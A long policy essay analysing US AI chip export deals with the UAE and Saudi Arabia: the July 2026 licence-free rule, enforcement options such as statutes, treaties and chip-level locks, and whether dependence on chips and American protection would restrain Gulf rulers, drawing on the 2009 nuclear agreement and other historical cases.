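Fearon's discussion of strategic territory applies even better to chips. In 1939 Stalin demanded islands and border land from Finland. The Finns refused, partly because giving up the land would have made the next Soviet demand harder to resist, and the Soviet Union invaded. Handing over chips likewise changes what the recipient can demand later. A ruler with few chips will accept almost any condition to get more. Once he has a million of them and engineers who can run them, he has less to lose by ignoring the conditions and, if AI is powerful by then, much more to gain.

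The United States can abandon the export conditions even if it doesn't grow stronger. The Gulf states made these commitments to the United States, so Washington can release them from their obligations. An administration might do this in return for investment or help against Iran, or because Nvidia wants the sales. Saudi dissidents and Americans too young to vote could be affected, but they have no say in the decision.

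The Gulf states have the opposite worry, that a later US president will stop the supply of chips. This gives them a reason to import as many as they can while it is easy.

### From the framework to the first approvals

The published terms of the May 2025 agreement with the UAE are brief. In the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025), the United States agrees to help with the Abu Dhabi campus, which is to meet "robust US security standards". The two governments also agree to make Emirati investment in the United States easier and to set up a working group within 30 days. The statement does not specify a number of chips, a penalty or an end date.

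The U.S. Department of Commerce wrote that the two countries would improve checks on who gets to use the computing power. KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* quotes the White House as mentioning "historic commitments" by the UAE to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones and to prevent diversion.

The best-known term, 500,000 chips a year, appears in neither government's main statement. Reuters, in a story carried by Malay Mail (2025), attributed it to two unnamed sources and described a draft agreement that might last until 2030. The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes announced Emirati plans to buy that many chips a year from 2025 to 2027. Because these accounts differ by three years on how long the agreement runs, outsiders can hardly tell whether anyone has broken it.

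Saudi Arabia's terms are even vaguer. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) covers the AI memorandum of November 2025 in one sentence, which says the kingdom will get American systems while the technology is protected from "foreign influence". The White House had no further details when Kelley, a reporter for Nextgov/FCW, asked. The next day Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the Saudi foreign minister signed a separate partnership that includes the supply of advanced chips, according to AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf.

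Hours later, the United States approved its first large sales to the two Gulf companies themselves. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each, provided both met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The department didn't list these requirements and was still "engaging with the companies" about them, which suggests it hadn't settled the details when it announced the approval.

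These approvals still gave Washington fairly strong leverage over the companies. They set a public maximum, and the companies would have to ask again to buy more. At 35,000 chips per approval, Humain would have needed about seventeen more approvals to buy the 600,000 it wanted, and Washington could have reviewed Humain's conduct before granting each one.

Monitoring was also improving, so Washington was getting better at detecting breaches. After the US-UAE working group met in March 2026, the State Department promised the UAE continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance". G42's monitored computing system was operating by then, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). G42 and its American partners were also considering a "common operating picture" as a further mechanism. A few months later, Washington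 gave up most of its chances to refuse a sale.

### The rule of July 2026

On 10 July 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security added a list of approved recipients to its regulations for the UAE. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, published in the Federal Register, keeps a general licence requirement for advanced AI chips but gives listed recipients licence-free status, meaning that they can receive controlled chips without a separate American licence for each export.

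| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced AI chips | Expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the defence ministry and armed forces | Licence-free | None |
| G42 and Core42 | Licence-free | 6 April 2027, unless the bureau gives notice otherwise |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Licence-free | None |
| MGX | Licence required, but the bureau intends to "favorably review" applications | None |
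| Other companies, including state-owned corporations | Licence required, unless the bureau adds them to the list | Not applicable |

The final recipient and every end user of the chips must be on the list, so G42 can't use its status to buy chips for an unlisted company.

The entry for government agencies matters most to the critics' argument. The defence ministry can now order American chips in its own name, and its permission has no expiry date. Government agencies can also receive many other sensitive goods under a licence exception called Strategic Trade Authorization. These include some the United States controls for "crime control" reasons, a category meant partly to protect human rights.

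The published rule sets no limit on quantity and mentions neither the 500,000 chips a year nor the one-fifth share for G42. The bureau calls the new access "consistent with" the May 2025 framework, so both limits may remain in documents that neither government has published. Mattone (2026), in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, an article in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, concluded that G42 could now buy the most advanced processors without limit, which is correct under the published rule.

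The remaining limits on use are mostly about China and weapons. According to the law firm Covington, an exporter still needs a licence to send chips to a company in the UAE whose headquarters or parent is in China. It also needs one if it knows that the chips will train AI for Chinese parties to use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Nothing in the July rule deals with surveillance of the UAE's own residents or with what the Emirati armed forces may do with AI, so a ministry could use its chips to read every message in the country without breaking any of the rule's conditions.

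The bureau made the rule without public comment. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such rules from the usual requirement to publish a proposal and wait for responses. The rule also counts as "not significant" for White House review. The bureau expects the rule to reduce export licence applications by about 50 a year, which it estimates will save $950 in paperwork.

The sentence on MGX drew the loudest political objection. MGX had used a digital currency from a company affiliated with President Trump's family to invest $2 billion in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC story reposted by ChinaTechNews.com. Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the rule. The connection gives outsiders another reason to doubt that Washington will always decide such questions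 on security grounds, though it doesn't prove that the investment affected the rule.

### The deadline for G42

G42 and its cloud company, Core42, have until 6 April 2027 to become "U.S. companies" or apply again. The rule doesn't define the term. Selling a bare majority stake to Americans might be enough, or the bureau might also require a new headquarters and a different board.

A new application would go to the commerce secretary, who has 30 days to decide after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The president can dismiss all three, and Congress has no vote, so the deadline is unlikely to stop a president who wants G42 to keep its status.

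Even so, the deadline seems to have influenced the company. Within days of the rule, The Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). By September its executives had reportedly discussed selling a majority. A permission that expires automatically puts pressure on the recipient without requiring US officials to confront it. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, however, expects the new status to strengthen AI security and has disputed "inaccurate" commentary about it, according to Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*.

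If the status lapsed, G42 would keep the chips it already had, because the rule doesn't require the company to return any. The rule also sets no limit on how many chips G42 could import in the 270 days before the deadline, though Nvidia's supply and the unfinished buildings will limit the number.

### What fourteen months of changes show

The United States moved from the framework to the July rule in fourteen months. Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk had doubted in 2025 that Washington would hold firm.

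Supporters can reasonably argue that the UAE has earned the new terms where leaks to China are concerned. G42 removed its Chinese equipment and built the monitoring system, an American export control officer works in the country, and the bureau credits the Emirati government with effective controls of its own. Supporters could conclude that the conditions worked and that Washington could safely relax them. But good conduct by Sheikh Mohamed's government is little evidence of how his successor's government will behave, and the next ruler's defence ministry will inherit the same licence-free status unless somebody removes it.

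Washington could remove it just as quickly, because the bureau can take a name off the list without public comment. The bureau could also tighten some controls without writing a new rule. Covington points out that the Biden administration's diffusion rule, which requires a licence for advanced chips worldwide, is still in the regulations. In May 2025 a senior Commerce official told enforcement staff to ignore it, but the July rule relies on part of its text to keep controlling chips going to unlisted Emirati buyers. Unless the bureau repeals the diffusion rule, a later president could revive much of it by withdrawing the May 2025 instruction.

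The conditions are therefore about as strict as the sitting US president wants, so terms signed in 2025 can't be relied on to restrain a ruler in 2040. But a future president alarmed by what AI had become could also cut off new deliveries within days, which weakens the most pessimistic form of premise 5.

Saudi Arabia has received no comparable rule. Humain still depends on licences, and the 27,000 chips in its October 2026 plan would fit within the 35,000 that Washington approved in 2025. The kingdom will presumably ask for the UAE's terms eventually. If Washington agrees, the Saudi government, which already controls Humain, would also be free of most American limits on how many chips it can buy.

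### The bills in Congress

Congress could take some of this discretion away from the president. In November 2026 the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, urged Congress to pass several chip bills. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, wanted chip controls in the annual defence bill. Hancock reports that supporters of the bills gained new arguments from the turmoil at Nvidia, whose chief executive had just left.

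Three bills got most of the attention, and all are mainly about China. The AI Overwatch Act, in its original form, would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China and other adversaries. The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking equipment. The Chip Security Act would matter more in the Gulf, because it would require advanced chips to have a way to confirm their location after export. That would help catch smuggling from Abu Dhabi, but it would not limit how many chips an Emirati ministry could have or what the ministry could do with them.

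Hancock's article includes the view that Congress has limited direct power over export conditions because the executive branch issues export licences. This is true under current law, but Congress gave the executive branch that power in the 2018 act and could take some of it back.

### Stronger legal forms

A statute would be harder to undo than a rule. If Congress capped the number of chips sold to the Gulf, or barred sales to foreign defence ministries, a later president would need a new law to change that. But many such laws let the president waive them in the national interest, so Congress would have to leave out that clause to bind later presidents.

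Congress can stop a large arms sale proposed by the president only by passing a resolution, which the president can veto, and it has never blocked a sale this way. If a law instead required Congress to approve each increase in chip sales to the Gulf, inaction would block the increase, and those who wanted to sell more would have to win a vote. Congress would have to be fairly alarmed to limit a president's power like this, and Nvidia would lobby hard against it.

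Even a clear statute depends on someone to enforce it. In January 2025 a law took effect that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or lose access to the market. Congress had passed the law with large majorities, and the Supreme Court had just upheld it. But President Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it and kept extending the order for about a year.

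A treaty would do more to bind the Gulf states, at least legally, because it would still apply after a change of ruler. It would do less to bind the United States, where two-thirds of the Senate must approve a treaty but presidents have withdrawn from several without asking the Senate again, as Trump did from a nuclear arms treaty with Russia in 2019. The two governments could also amend a treaty if both wanted easier terms.

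Ownership rules are different because they give particular people a personal reason to comply. If Americans really controlled G42, its directors would have to answer to American courts and could go to prison for breaking export law. Emirati officials would also find it harder to quietly change how the chips are used. But a majority sale would probably let G42 join the eight American companies on the July list, whose listings have no expiry date, and Washington would then lose the April 2027 deadline that G42 now faces. If the Emirati owners kept control of important decisions through a private agreement, the United States would have given up that deadline for a change of control that existed only on paper.

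### Limits built into the chips

Chips could enforce some conditions themselves. To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a message, and the chip answers with a digital signature that only it can produce. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the answer comes back within four milliseconds, the chip can be at most 400 kilometres away. Using several servers in known places can narrow down the location further, but this method does not show what the chip is doing.

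Engineers could also design chips that slow down or stop unless they receive a new digital permit every few months. This would make the penalty almost automatic, since US officials could impose it by not renewing the permit, without sending anyone to Abu Dhabi or persuading a president to act. Chips already shipped presumably lack this feature. Nvidia argued in 2025 that its chips should not have kill switches, partly because hackers might learn to use them.

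A Gulf government would have the machines for years and could pay skilled people to defeat the lock. It would also have to agree to buy locked chips in the first place. The biggest problem is that the limits depend on whoever issues the permits. An administration that gave the Emirati armed forces licence-free status could just as easily give them a ten-year permit. Technical limits are therefore useful when a Gulf ruler breaks his commitments, but much less so if the US president doesn't object.

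### The nuclear agreement of 2009

The best evidence that terms between these governments can last is the American civil nuclear agreement with the UAE, under which the UAE gave up enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel. Enrichment raises the share of uranium that splits easily. Most reactors need enriched fuel, but the same machines, run for longer, can produce material for a bomb. Reprocessing can extract plutonium, which can also be used in bombs.

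Article 7 of the agreement, published by the U.S. House of Representatives as *Agreement for Cooperation* (2009), makes this Emirati policy a legal obligation. If the UAE broke it, the United States could stop cooperating, demand the return of the equipment and material it had supplied, and end the agreement with 90 days' notice. Important controls on the equipment and material would continue after the agreement ended. In return, the United States promised to try to ensure a reliable supply of fuel.

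George W. Bush's secretary of state signed a first version of the U.S.-UAE nuclear cooperation agreement in January 2009, and the Obama administration signed a new one in May. Congress had 90 days of session to review it before it took effect on 17 December, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program and Proposed U.S. Nuclear Cooperation*. The agreement runs for 30 years, so its ban on uranium enrichment should last until 2039.

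The nuclear cooperation agreement between the United States and the UAE has held for almost seventeen years, through three changes of American president and one change of ruler in Abu Dhabi. An American agreement with a hereditary monarchy can evidently outlast the leaders who made it. The UAE now has four South Korean reactors at Barakah, which produce about a quarter of its electricity, but it has no enrichment plant.

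But the agreement has faced few hard tests. *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard* (Menton, 2026) points out that most states find it cheaper to buy enriched uranium than to make it. The UAE therefore had little commercial reason to want the enrichment it gave up. After the 2015 nuclear deal let Iran, a rival, keep enriching, the UAE's ambassador reportedly told an American congressman that his country no longer felt bound by its promise not to enrich, though it didn't start doing so.

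In 2026 the strain came from Washington. According to NucNet, the Trump administration signed a nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia in July and sent it to Congress the next month. Gardner and Landay (2026) reported that the agreement doesn't bar the kingdom from enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel. It also doesn't require the Additional Protocol, which gives International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors wider access. The UAE had to bring that protocol into force before American nuclear exports could begin.

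People disagree about how much the United States concedes on enrichment in the Saudi agreement. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* says it confirms American support for a Saudi decision to enrich. Menton sees only a possible path to enrichment, which requires a two-year joint study first and doesn't oblige the United States to supply the technology. Menton expected the agreement to take effect, because Congress would need a veto-proof majority to stop it.

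The UAE's agreement entitles it to terms at least as favourable as those of any other Middle Eastern state without nuclear weapons, and it can ask for a revision if a neighbour gets better ones. So if the UAE's ban on enrichment ends early, it may well be because the United States gave a neighbour better terms.

### Whether chips could have similar terms

The nuclear agreement lasted largely because it kept a capability out of the country. To break Article 7, the UAE would have to design, build and run an enrichment plant, which would take years and give the United States a good chance of noticing in time. In Powell's terms, the agreement prevented the sudden shift in power that makes promises fail. The chip deals transfer the capability and depend on promises about its use. A ministry can break those promises within hours by loading different software.

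Uranium is also much easier to inspect than computing. Inspectors can weigh and seal it, and a missing quantity is evidence that something is wrong. A computer's log is easier to falsify, and inspectors may learn little from even an accurate log about why a government wanted a list of names.

As a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the UAE has also promised almost every other country not to build nuclear weapons and has accepted IAEA inspections. Those obligations would remain if an American president excused the UAE from Article 7. AI has no comparable treaty or inspectorate, so if the United States drops a condition on chips, nobody else can insist on it.

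The two texts also differ on points unrelated to technology, where officials could have written chip terms more like the nuclear ones. Article 4 of the nuclear agreement limits the sensitive material in the UAE to what its reactors and related work need. The agreement covers only peaceful purposes, which it defines to exclude any military purpose. The July rule sets no limit on quantity and names the armed forces as an approved recipient.

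Chips give the exporter more leverage than reactors in one respect, because the recipient has to keep buying new ones, while a reactor can run for sixty years on fuel that several countries sell. How much this restrains a later government depends on who else can make good chips by then.

The closest equivalent to the 2009 bargain would be for the Gulf states to buy AI the way the UAE buys reactor fuel. American companies would own and run the machines, and the Gulf governments would pay for the work without owning large clusters themselves. In exchange, the United States would have to promise a reliable supply. The Gulf states would want a firmer commitment than a promise to "endeavor" after Washington cut off foreign customers' access to Anthropic's models in June 2026.

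This would be a much bigger sacrifice than giving up enrichment. The UAE could have nuclear power without enrichment, but its government wants its own AI so that it doesn't have to ask a foreign company for permission. The United States could perhaps have got such terms in early 2025, when neither country could buy many good chips without US consent. It has since given the Emirati armed forces licence-free access, and getting those terms now would mean taking something away from an ally that fought beside it.

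## Whether dependence on foreign chips and protection would restrain the Gulf states

Supporters of the campuses have a good reply to worries about weak agreements. A Gulf ruler who wants advanced AI needs new American chips every few years, American software and staff at many of his sites, and American missiles to shoot down Iranian drones. He could lose all of these by turning on Washington, so what he signed may hardly matter. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, who are critics, similarly call refusing the next batch of chips Washington's strongest tool.

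Dependence on foreign chips and protection restrains a ruler who wants to sell computing abroad or keep up with other states much more than it restrains one who mainly wants to control his own country. Either way, the restraint works only if Washington is willing to give up what it gets from him.

### What a cut-off would do

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 and projects similar growth in 2026. Suppose the Gulf states held 6 per cent of the stock, probably more than they will have by 2030, and Washington then stopped all chip deliveries to them. If the world total kept tripling each year, their share would fall to 2 per cent after one year and about 0.7 per cent after two, even if every chip they had kept working.

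The fall would be much slower if the rest of the world were building more slowly.

| Growth of the world's AI compute | Gulf share after one year | After two years | Time for the share to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times a year (as in 2025) | 2.0% | 0.7% | 8 months |
| 2.5 times a year | 2.4% | 1.0% | 9 months |
| 1.25 times a year (Europe 2031's forecast for 2031) | 4.8% | 3.8% | 3 years |

The threat is therefore strongest now, when the Gulf has very little compute to lose. By 2031 the Gulf could have several gigawatts running, and a country whose ruler defied Washington might still have half its share of the world's compute when the next American president took office.

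A cut-off would hurt the Gulf's AI business most. G42 and Humain hope to serve customers across Asia and Africa, who would soon find newer chips elsewhere, and the American companies would withdraw their models and engineers. Both governments see AI as a replacement for oil income, so the threat is serious and probably does a lot to keep them close to Washington today.

But the chips already in the country, and the Nvidia software installed on them, would keep running. The ruler's engineers would get no more fixes from Nvidia, but they could still load open-weight models. They might also get more out of the same chips each year. If the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps halving about every eight months, as Epoch AI estimated for language models in 2024, the chips could do roughly eight times as much after two years. That estimate is for training, and the gains in running finished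 models may be larger or smaller.

A cut-off would also take effect slowly compared with some of the things a ruler might do. If he needed six months to put AI in charge of his police and security services, he would still have nearly all his chips at the end. By the time the penalty hurt, he might no longer need what Washington was withholding, which is the commitment problem again.

### How long the chips would last

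Estimates of an AI chip's life range from two years to more than eight, partly because people define it differently. Chips have a fairly short life for training leading models. Epoch AI found that, across five modern chip designs, developers last used them for a frontier model a median of 3.9 years after release. A ruler who lost his supply of chips would be unable to compete at training such models within a few years, but he would probably not have built the best ones even with a steady supply.

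The commercial life of a chip may be shorter still. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) argues that an old chip can become uneconomical to run once a new one does far more work with the same electricity. In December 2025 an H100 rented for about $2.10 an hour, down from more than $8 at its peak. But Epoch AI reports that prices for chip time have risen by about 30 per cent in 2026, so the market for old chips is stronger than it looked. The argument also assumes that the owner can buy the new chip. Under a cut-off, the owner would have no better use for the electricity and so would have good reason to keep running the old chips.

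How long a Gulf state could manage without new foreign chips depends partly on how soon its existing ones break. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, uses data from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. In its best-cooled section, more than 95 per cent of the Nvidia chips survived three years. After six years, survival ranged from a little over 60 per cent to more than 90 per cent, depending on where a chip sat. Amazon's cloud chief claimed in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia released in 2020.

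Newer chips run hotter and seem to fail more often. SpaceDaily cites a Meta study that found an annual failure rate of 9 per cent, though Nvidia maintains that chips last four to six years. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from chip failures, IBM reported monthly hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent, with many failures needing repair by the vendor.

If a Gulf state lost access to its chip vendor, its engineers would have to take spare parts from broken machines, and they would be unable to fix some faults. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) found that memory problems caused about 23 per cent of the interruptions in a large training job, more than any other fault. This memory is sealed in the same package as the processor, so engineers usually have to replace the whole package.

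Suppose a ruler had 100,000 chips and could repair none of them. If 9 per cent failed each year, he would have about 62,000 left after five years. If 5 per cent failed each month, the worst of IBM's figures, he would have about 4,600. That is still slightly more than the 4,000 that might do the listening and reading of a secret police force the size of the Stasi. That estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, and if he needed 40,000 chips, he would have enough for nearly ten years at the slower rate but only about 18 months at the faster one.

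So a cut-off might eventually disarm a ruler at home, but Washington could easily have to wait a decade.

### Who else could supply them

AMD, Cerebras and most of Nvidia's other Western rivals are American too, and US export rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. A ruler who lost access to Nvidia's chips would probably turn to China, especially Huawei.

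Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent have spent nearly a decade building data centres and telecoms networks in Saudi Arabia, the UAE and their neighbours, according to The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026). Some of the Gulf's AI companies have since moved to American partners, but much of the Chinese equipment is still running.

China lacks spare chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that it probably made between 1 and 4 per cent as many AI chips as the United States in 2025, and they expect only 1 to 2 per cent in 2026. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and would deliver most or all of them inside China. A month later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei had offered buyers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia only a few thousand older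 chips.

The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If that stock triples in 2026, chipmakers will have added about 40 million. If China's output is 1 to 2 per cent of that addition, it will make 400,000 to 800,000. Even all of that would supply less than half of the roughly 2 million H100-equivalents expected from the full gigawatt of Stargate UAE, so China can't yet replace the United States as the chip supplier for a Gulf export industry.

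China might be able to keep a ruler's own government supplied with chips. A third to two-thirds of one year's Chinese output would match the roughly 250,000 H100-equivalents expected from the first phase in Abu Dhabi. Chinese companies want those chips themselves, but Beijing might think it worth sending some to pull a rich state away from Washington. Chinese chips use more power for the same work, but that is less of a problem in a country with its own gas. A wealthy buyer could also try smuggling, which has probably brought China more than twice as much compute as the first phase in Abu Dhabi will hold.

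The UAE has looked for another supplier before when it disliked American conditions. In December 2021 it suspended talks on buying 50 F-35 fighter aircraft, partly over restrictions on how it could operate them. Less than two weeks earlier it had ordered 80 Rafale fighters from France, accepting a less capable aircraft in exchange for fewer restrictions. No country can currently offer the UAE a similar alternative to American AI chips, but China may be able to by the 2030s.

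### The obsolescing bargain

An older theory suggests that the Gulf's position will improve anyway. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described what others later called the obsolescing bargain. Before a foreign company builds a mine or an oil field, it can walk away, so the host government offers generous terms. Once the site is built, the company can't move its investment. The risk that justified those terms has passed, and local staff are learning to run the site. The government then asks for more, and the company usually pays.

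Saudi oil followed this pattern closely. In 1933 the kingdom was poor and nobody knew whether it had oil, so it gave Standard Oil of California a 60-year concession. The company found oil in commercial quantities in 1938. By 1950 the king could demand half the profits of Aramco, the company that ran the concession. American tax rules let Aramco's owners subtract the payments from their US taxes, so the US Treasury bore much of the cost. The kingdom took over the company in stages during the 1970s and completed the purchase in 1980.

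Dependence on American protection did little to restrain Saudi Arabia in 1973, because the United States needed its oil. The kingdom relied on American weapons and military training, yet it joined the oil embargo against the United States that October. The embargo angered Washington, but in June 1974, less than three months after it ended, the two governments signed an agreement on economic and military cooperation.

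Aramco is a limited guide to AI because data centres need new equipment far more often than oil wells do. A well produces for decades after the foreign engineers leave, and by the 1970s Saudi Arabia could hire the skills it still lacked. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that chips and other computer equipment make up about 80 per cent of the cost of building a data centre, and that companies replace the chips and servers every three to six years. The Straits Times put the cost of Stargate UAE at $30 billion. At the same ratio, about $24 billion would be spent on equipment that the owner must replace within six years, mostly by buying from American companies.

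Bargaining power also depends on who paid for the investment. Vernon assumed that the foreign company did. At Stargate UAE, G42 reportedly pays, so the Emirati side has sunk its capital into buildings that need American chips, while the American companies can leave. Bargaining power could therefore shift towards Washington as the campus grows. Vernon's assumption fits better where Amazon or Microsoft has bought its own servers, but even there the companies may keep their bargaining power. Stephen Kobrin's 1987 study of foreign manufacturers in developing countries found little sign of the steady decline that mining and oil companies had suffered, partly because of changing technology.

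All this holds only for a ruler who wants to stay up to date. If the machines he already has are good enough for his purposes, he doesn't need the next $24 billion of equipment.

### Iran's F-14s

The Shah of Iran, then an American ally, ordered 80 F-14 fighters in 1974. The United States had delivered 79 of them when a revolution overthrew him in 1979. The new government, which was hostile to Washington, inherited some of the most advanced aircraft in the world, but the American technicians went home and the supply of parts stopped.

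Iran flew the F-14s throughout its war with Iraq from 1980 to 1988. Its engineers stripped some aircraft to repair others and learned to make some parts themselves, and Iranian agents smuggled in more from the United States. Estimates of how many could fly at any one time vary widely, but the number was certainly far below 79. The Reagan administration also broke the US embargo in 1985 and 1986 by secretly selling Iran missiles and parts for its air defences, in what became known as the Iran-Contra affair.

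The US Navy retired its F-14s in 2006, and the government had many of them shredded to keep the parts away from Iran. Iran was still flying a few of its own in the 2020s. They had been good enough against Iraq, but by then they were far too outdated to fight a modern air force. Israel destroyed some of them on the ground in June 2025.

AI chips age much faster than fighters. The F-14 was still a first-rate aircraft ten years after the revolution, while a ten-year-old chip does a small fraction of a new one's work. Chips also need an enormous amount of power and cooling, and an enemy can attack the equipment that supplies them. In other ways, chips would be easier to keep running. A fleet of 100,000 identical chips offers far more spares than 79 aircraft, and losing half the chips leaves half the capacity. New software can also make an old chip more capable in a way it can't for an F-14, because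 the chip can run a better model than it did when it was new.

The most important difference is that a fighter has to face other countries' fighters, while an old chip used to read the messages of people in Riyadh has no such opponent. The F-14s suggest that ending support would weaken a hostile successor's power abroad within a decade or so but leave him much of his power at home. They also show that a successor may want very different things from the man who signed the contract.

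### Protection and the war with Iran

Both Gulf states depend on the United States for defence at least as much as for chips, and this dependence has sometimes changed their behaviour. In 2021 the UAE stopped construction at a port near Abu Dhabi after American officials warned that China was secretly building a military site there. But Saudi Arabia bombed Yemen for years with American aircraft and bombs. Washington could probably have grounded much of the Saudi air force by withdrawing maintenance and spare parts, but it never did. President Biden suspended some bomb sales in 2021 and resumed them in 2024.

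The 2026 war tested this protection. On 1 March, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. According to Brookings, the attacks damaged the buildings, cut power and set off fire suppression systems, whose water did further harm. Six months later, Amazon announced that it could not recover data held only in one of its three UAE zones, and its Bahrain region was effectively offline (Haranas 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). A few cheap drones had shut down some American computing in the Gulf for months, which no export condition has yet done.

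In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed its location on a map. The Straits Times confirmed that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had also attacked. American protection is therefore part of the reason the site is a target.

The attacks probably made the UAE want American help more. Despite this dependence, they also put it in a better position to win concessions from Washington, which cited Emirati support in the war when it eased restrictions on chip exports in July.

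### Whether the redesign would free the compute from outside control

Emirati officials are now considering changes to the campus that would make it much harder to attack. Reuters's sources described a network of sites around the country, some underground, with missile and drone interceptors and electronic jamming. They also expected blast-resistant concrete and backup systems for power and cooling. The first phase would go ahead with some added protection against air attack.

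The interceptors would tie the UAE more closely to Washington. Its main long-range systems, Patriot and THAAD, are American, and a war uses up their missiles quickly. The UAE also bought a South Korean system in 2022, so it has some choice. But nobody else could soon replace American radar, warning and resupply, and Iran will probably remain a threat.

Unlike foreign protection, concrete and rock protect against any attacker and need no resupply. It is hard to imagine an American president bombing data centres in Abu Dhabi, but it might be easier to imagine in 2040, under different leaders and with far more powerful AI inside. A single site beside an airbase full of American troops would be much easier to disable than ten sites, some of them inside mountains. Sites with their own backup power would also be less vulnerable to sabotage of the grid.

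Even a buried data centre has weak points. A 200 MW site needs power lines, and it gives off about 200 MW of heat, so it also needs large cooling equipment with a path to the open air. Brookings notes that an attacker can take a large cluster offline by disabling its cooling or transformers, and doubts that hardening would work reliably against a long campaign by swarms of cheap drones. Building inside a mountain also wouldn't affect an American operator's ability to cancel keys or delete model weights remotely. Sites with no American operator lack that check, and the sites being considered for mountains would hold the most sensitive data, including the military's.

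Spreading the compute across cities would make large models harder to train, because the chips would need very fast links between sites. It would hardly affect running finished models, which is what a ruler needs for his police, ministries and most of his army. So the redesign would tie the UAE more closely to Washington against Iran, but give later American governments fewer ways to disable what the UAE runs for itself.

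### American companies that need the Gulf

American AI companies could also come to depend on the Gulf. AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* argues that opposition at home is pushing them to look abroad. It cites a Gallup poll in which 70 per cent of Americans opposed AI data centres in their area. *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas* (Bragg, 2026) reports that voters favoured limits in 52 of the 53 local and state ballot measures on data centres through November 2026. If companies can't build enough data centres at home, they will find it harder to give up those in the Gulf.

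For now, AI companies could give up their computing capacity in the Gulf. OpenAI had 1.9 GW of capacity at the end of 2025 and forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, according to Epoch AI. If that means 12 GW, the first phase of Stargate UAE would be less than 2 per cent of its capacity and the full gigawatt about 8 per cent. Losing 8 per cent would be painful, especially with chip time scarce and getting more expensive, but OpenAI would survive. After the Iranian attacks, most of Amazon's customers in the two countries moved their work to other regions. But that was ordinary cloud computing, and a company running AI agents at full capacity might have nowhere to move them.

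The reluctance would probably begin well before the dependence became critical. An American company that served customers from Abu Dhabi, and perhaps had an Emirati fund among its shareholders, would have good reason to lobby against a cut-off. It could plausibly argue that the cut-off would hurt it more than the ruler. Chipmakers would also lose sales. Hancock quotes Winter-Levy as expecting Nvidia to focus more on compliance after its chief executive's departure, but also to honour its Gulf contracts.

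The US government could come to depend on the campuses too. An article in Arab News argues that Washington now values the Gulf for helping to supply AI infrastructure, as well as for its oil, shipping lanes and bases. Brookings compares the situation to Taiwan's, where the concentration of chip factories gives Americans a reason to care about the island's defence, and warns that large training clusters abroad could lead to further American security commitments. A ruler's need for protection restrains him only while his protector could withdraw it without serious harm to itself. If American companies had much of their computing on his land, Washington would have to defend him for its own sake, much as it did when the land mattered for oil.

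President Trump may have interrupted this process. *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reported that on 20 November 2026 he announced that American companies could build data centres abroad but would face a "tremendous tax", and that he had not yet discussed the plan with his officials. He singled out a project in Finland. Bragg points out that only Congress can impose federal taxes and that Trump didn't explain how he would impose this one. MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) nevertheless counted the announcement as a new risk to $153 billion of planned projects in the region.

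A tax of this kind would make American companies less dependent on the Gulf, which should make it easier for the United States to cut the region off later. But it might not affect G42 or Humain. In *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*, Essaid (2026) suggests that uncertainty about American policy could give the region's own technology companies an edge. If Amazon and Oracle built less there and the state-backed companies built more, a larger share of the Gulf's chips would be in data centers where Americans don't decide how they are used.
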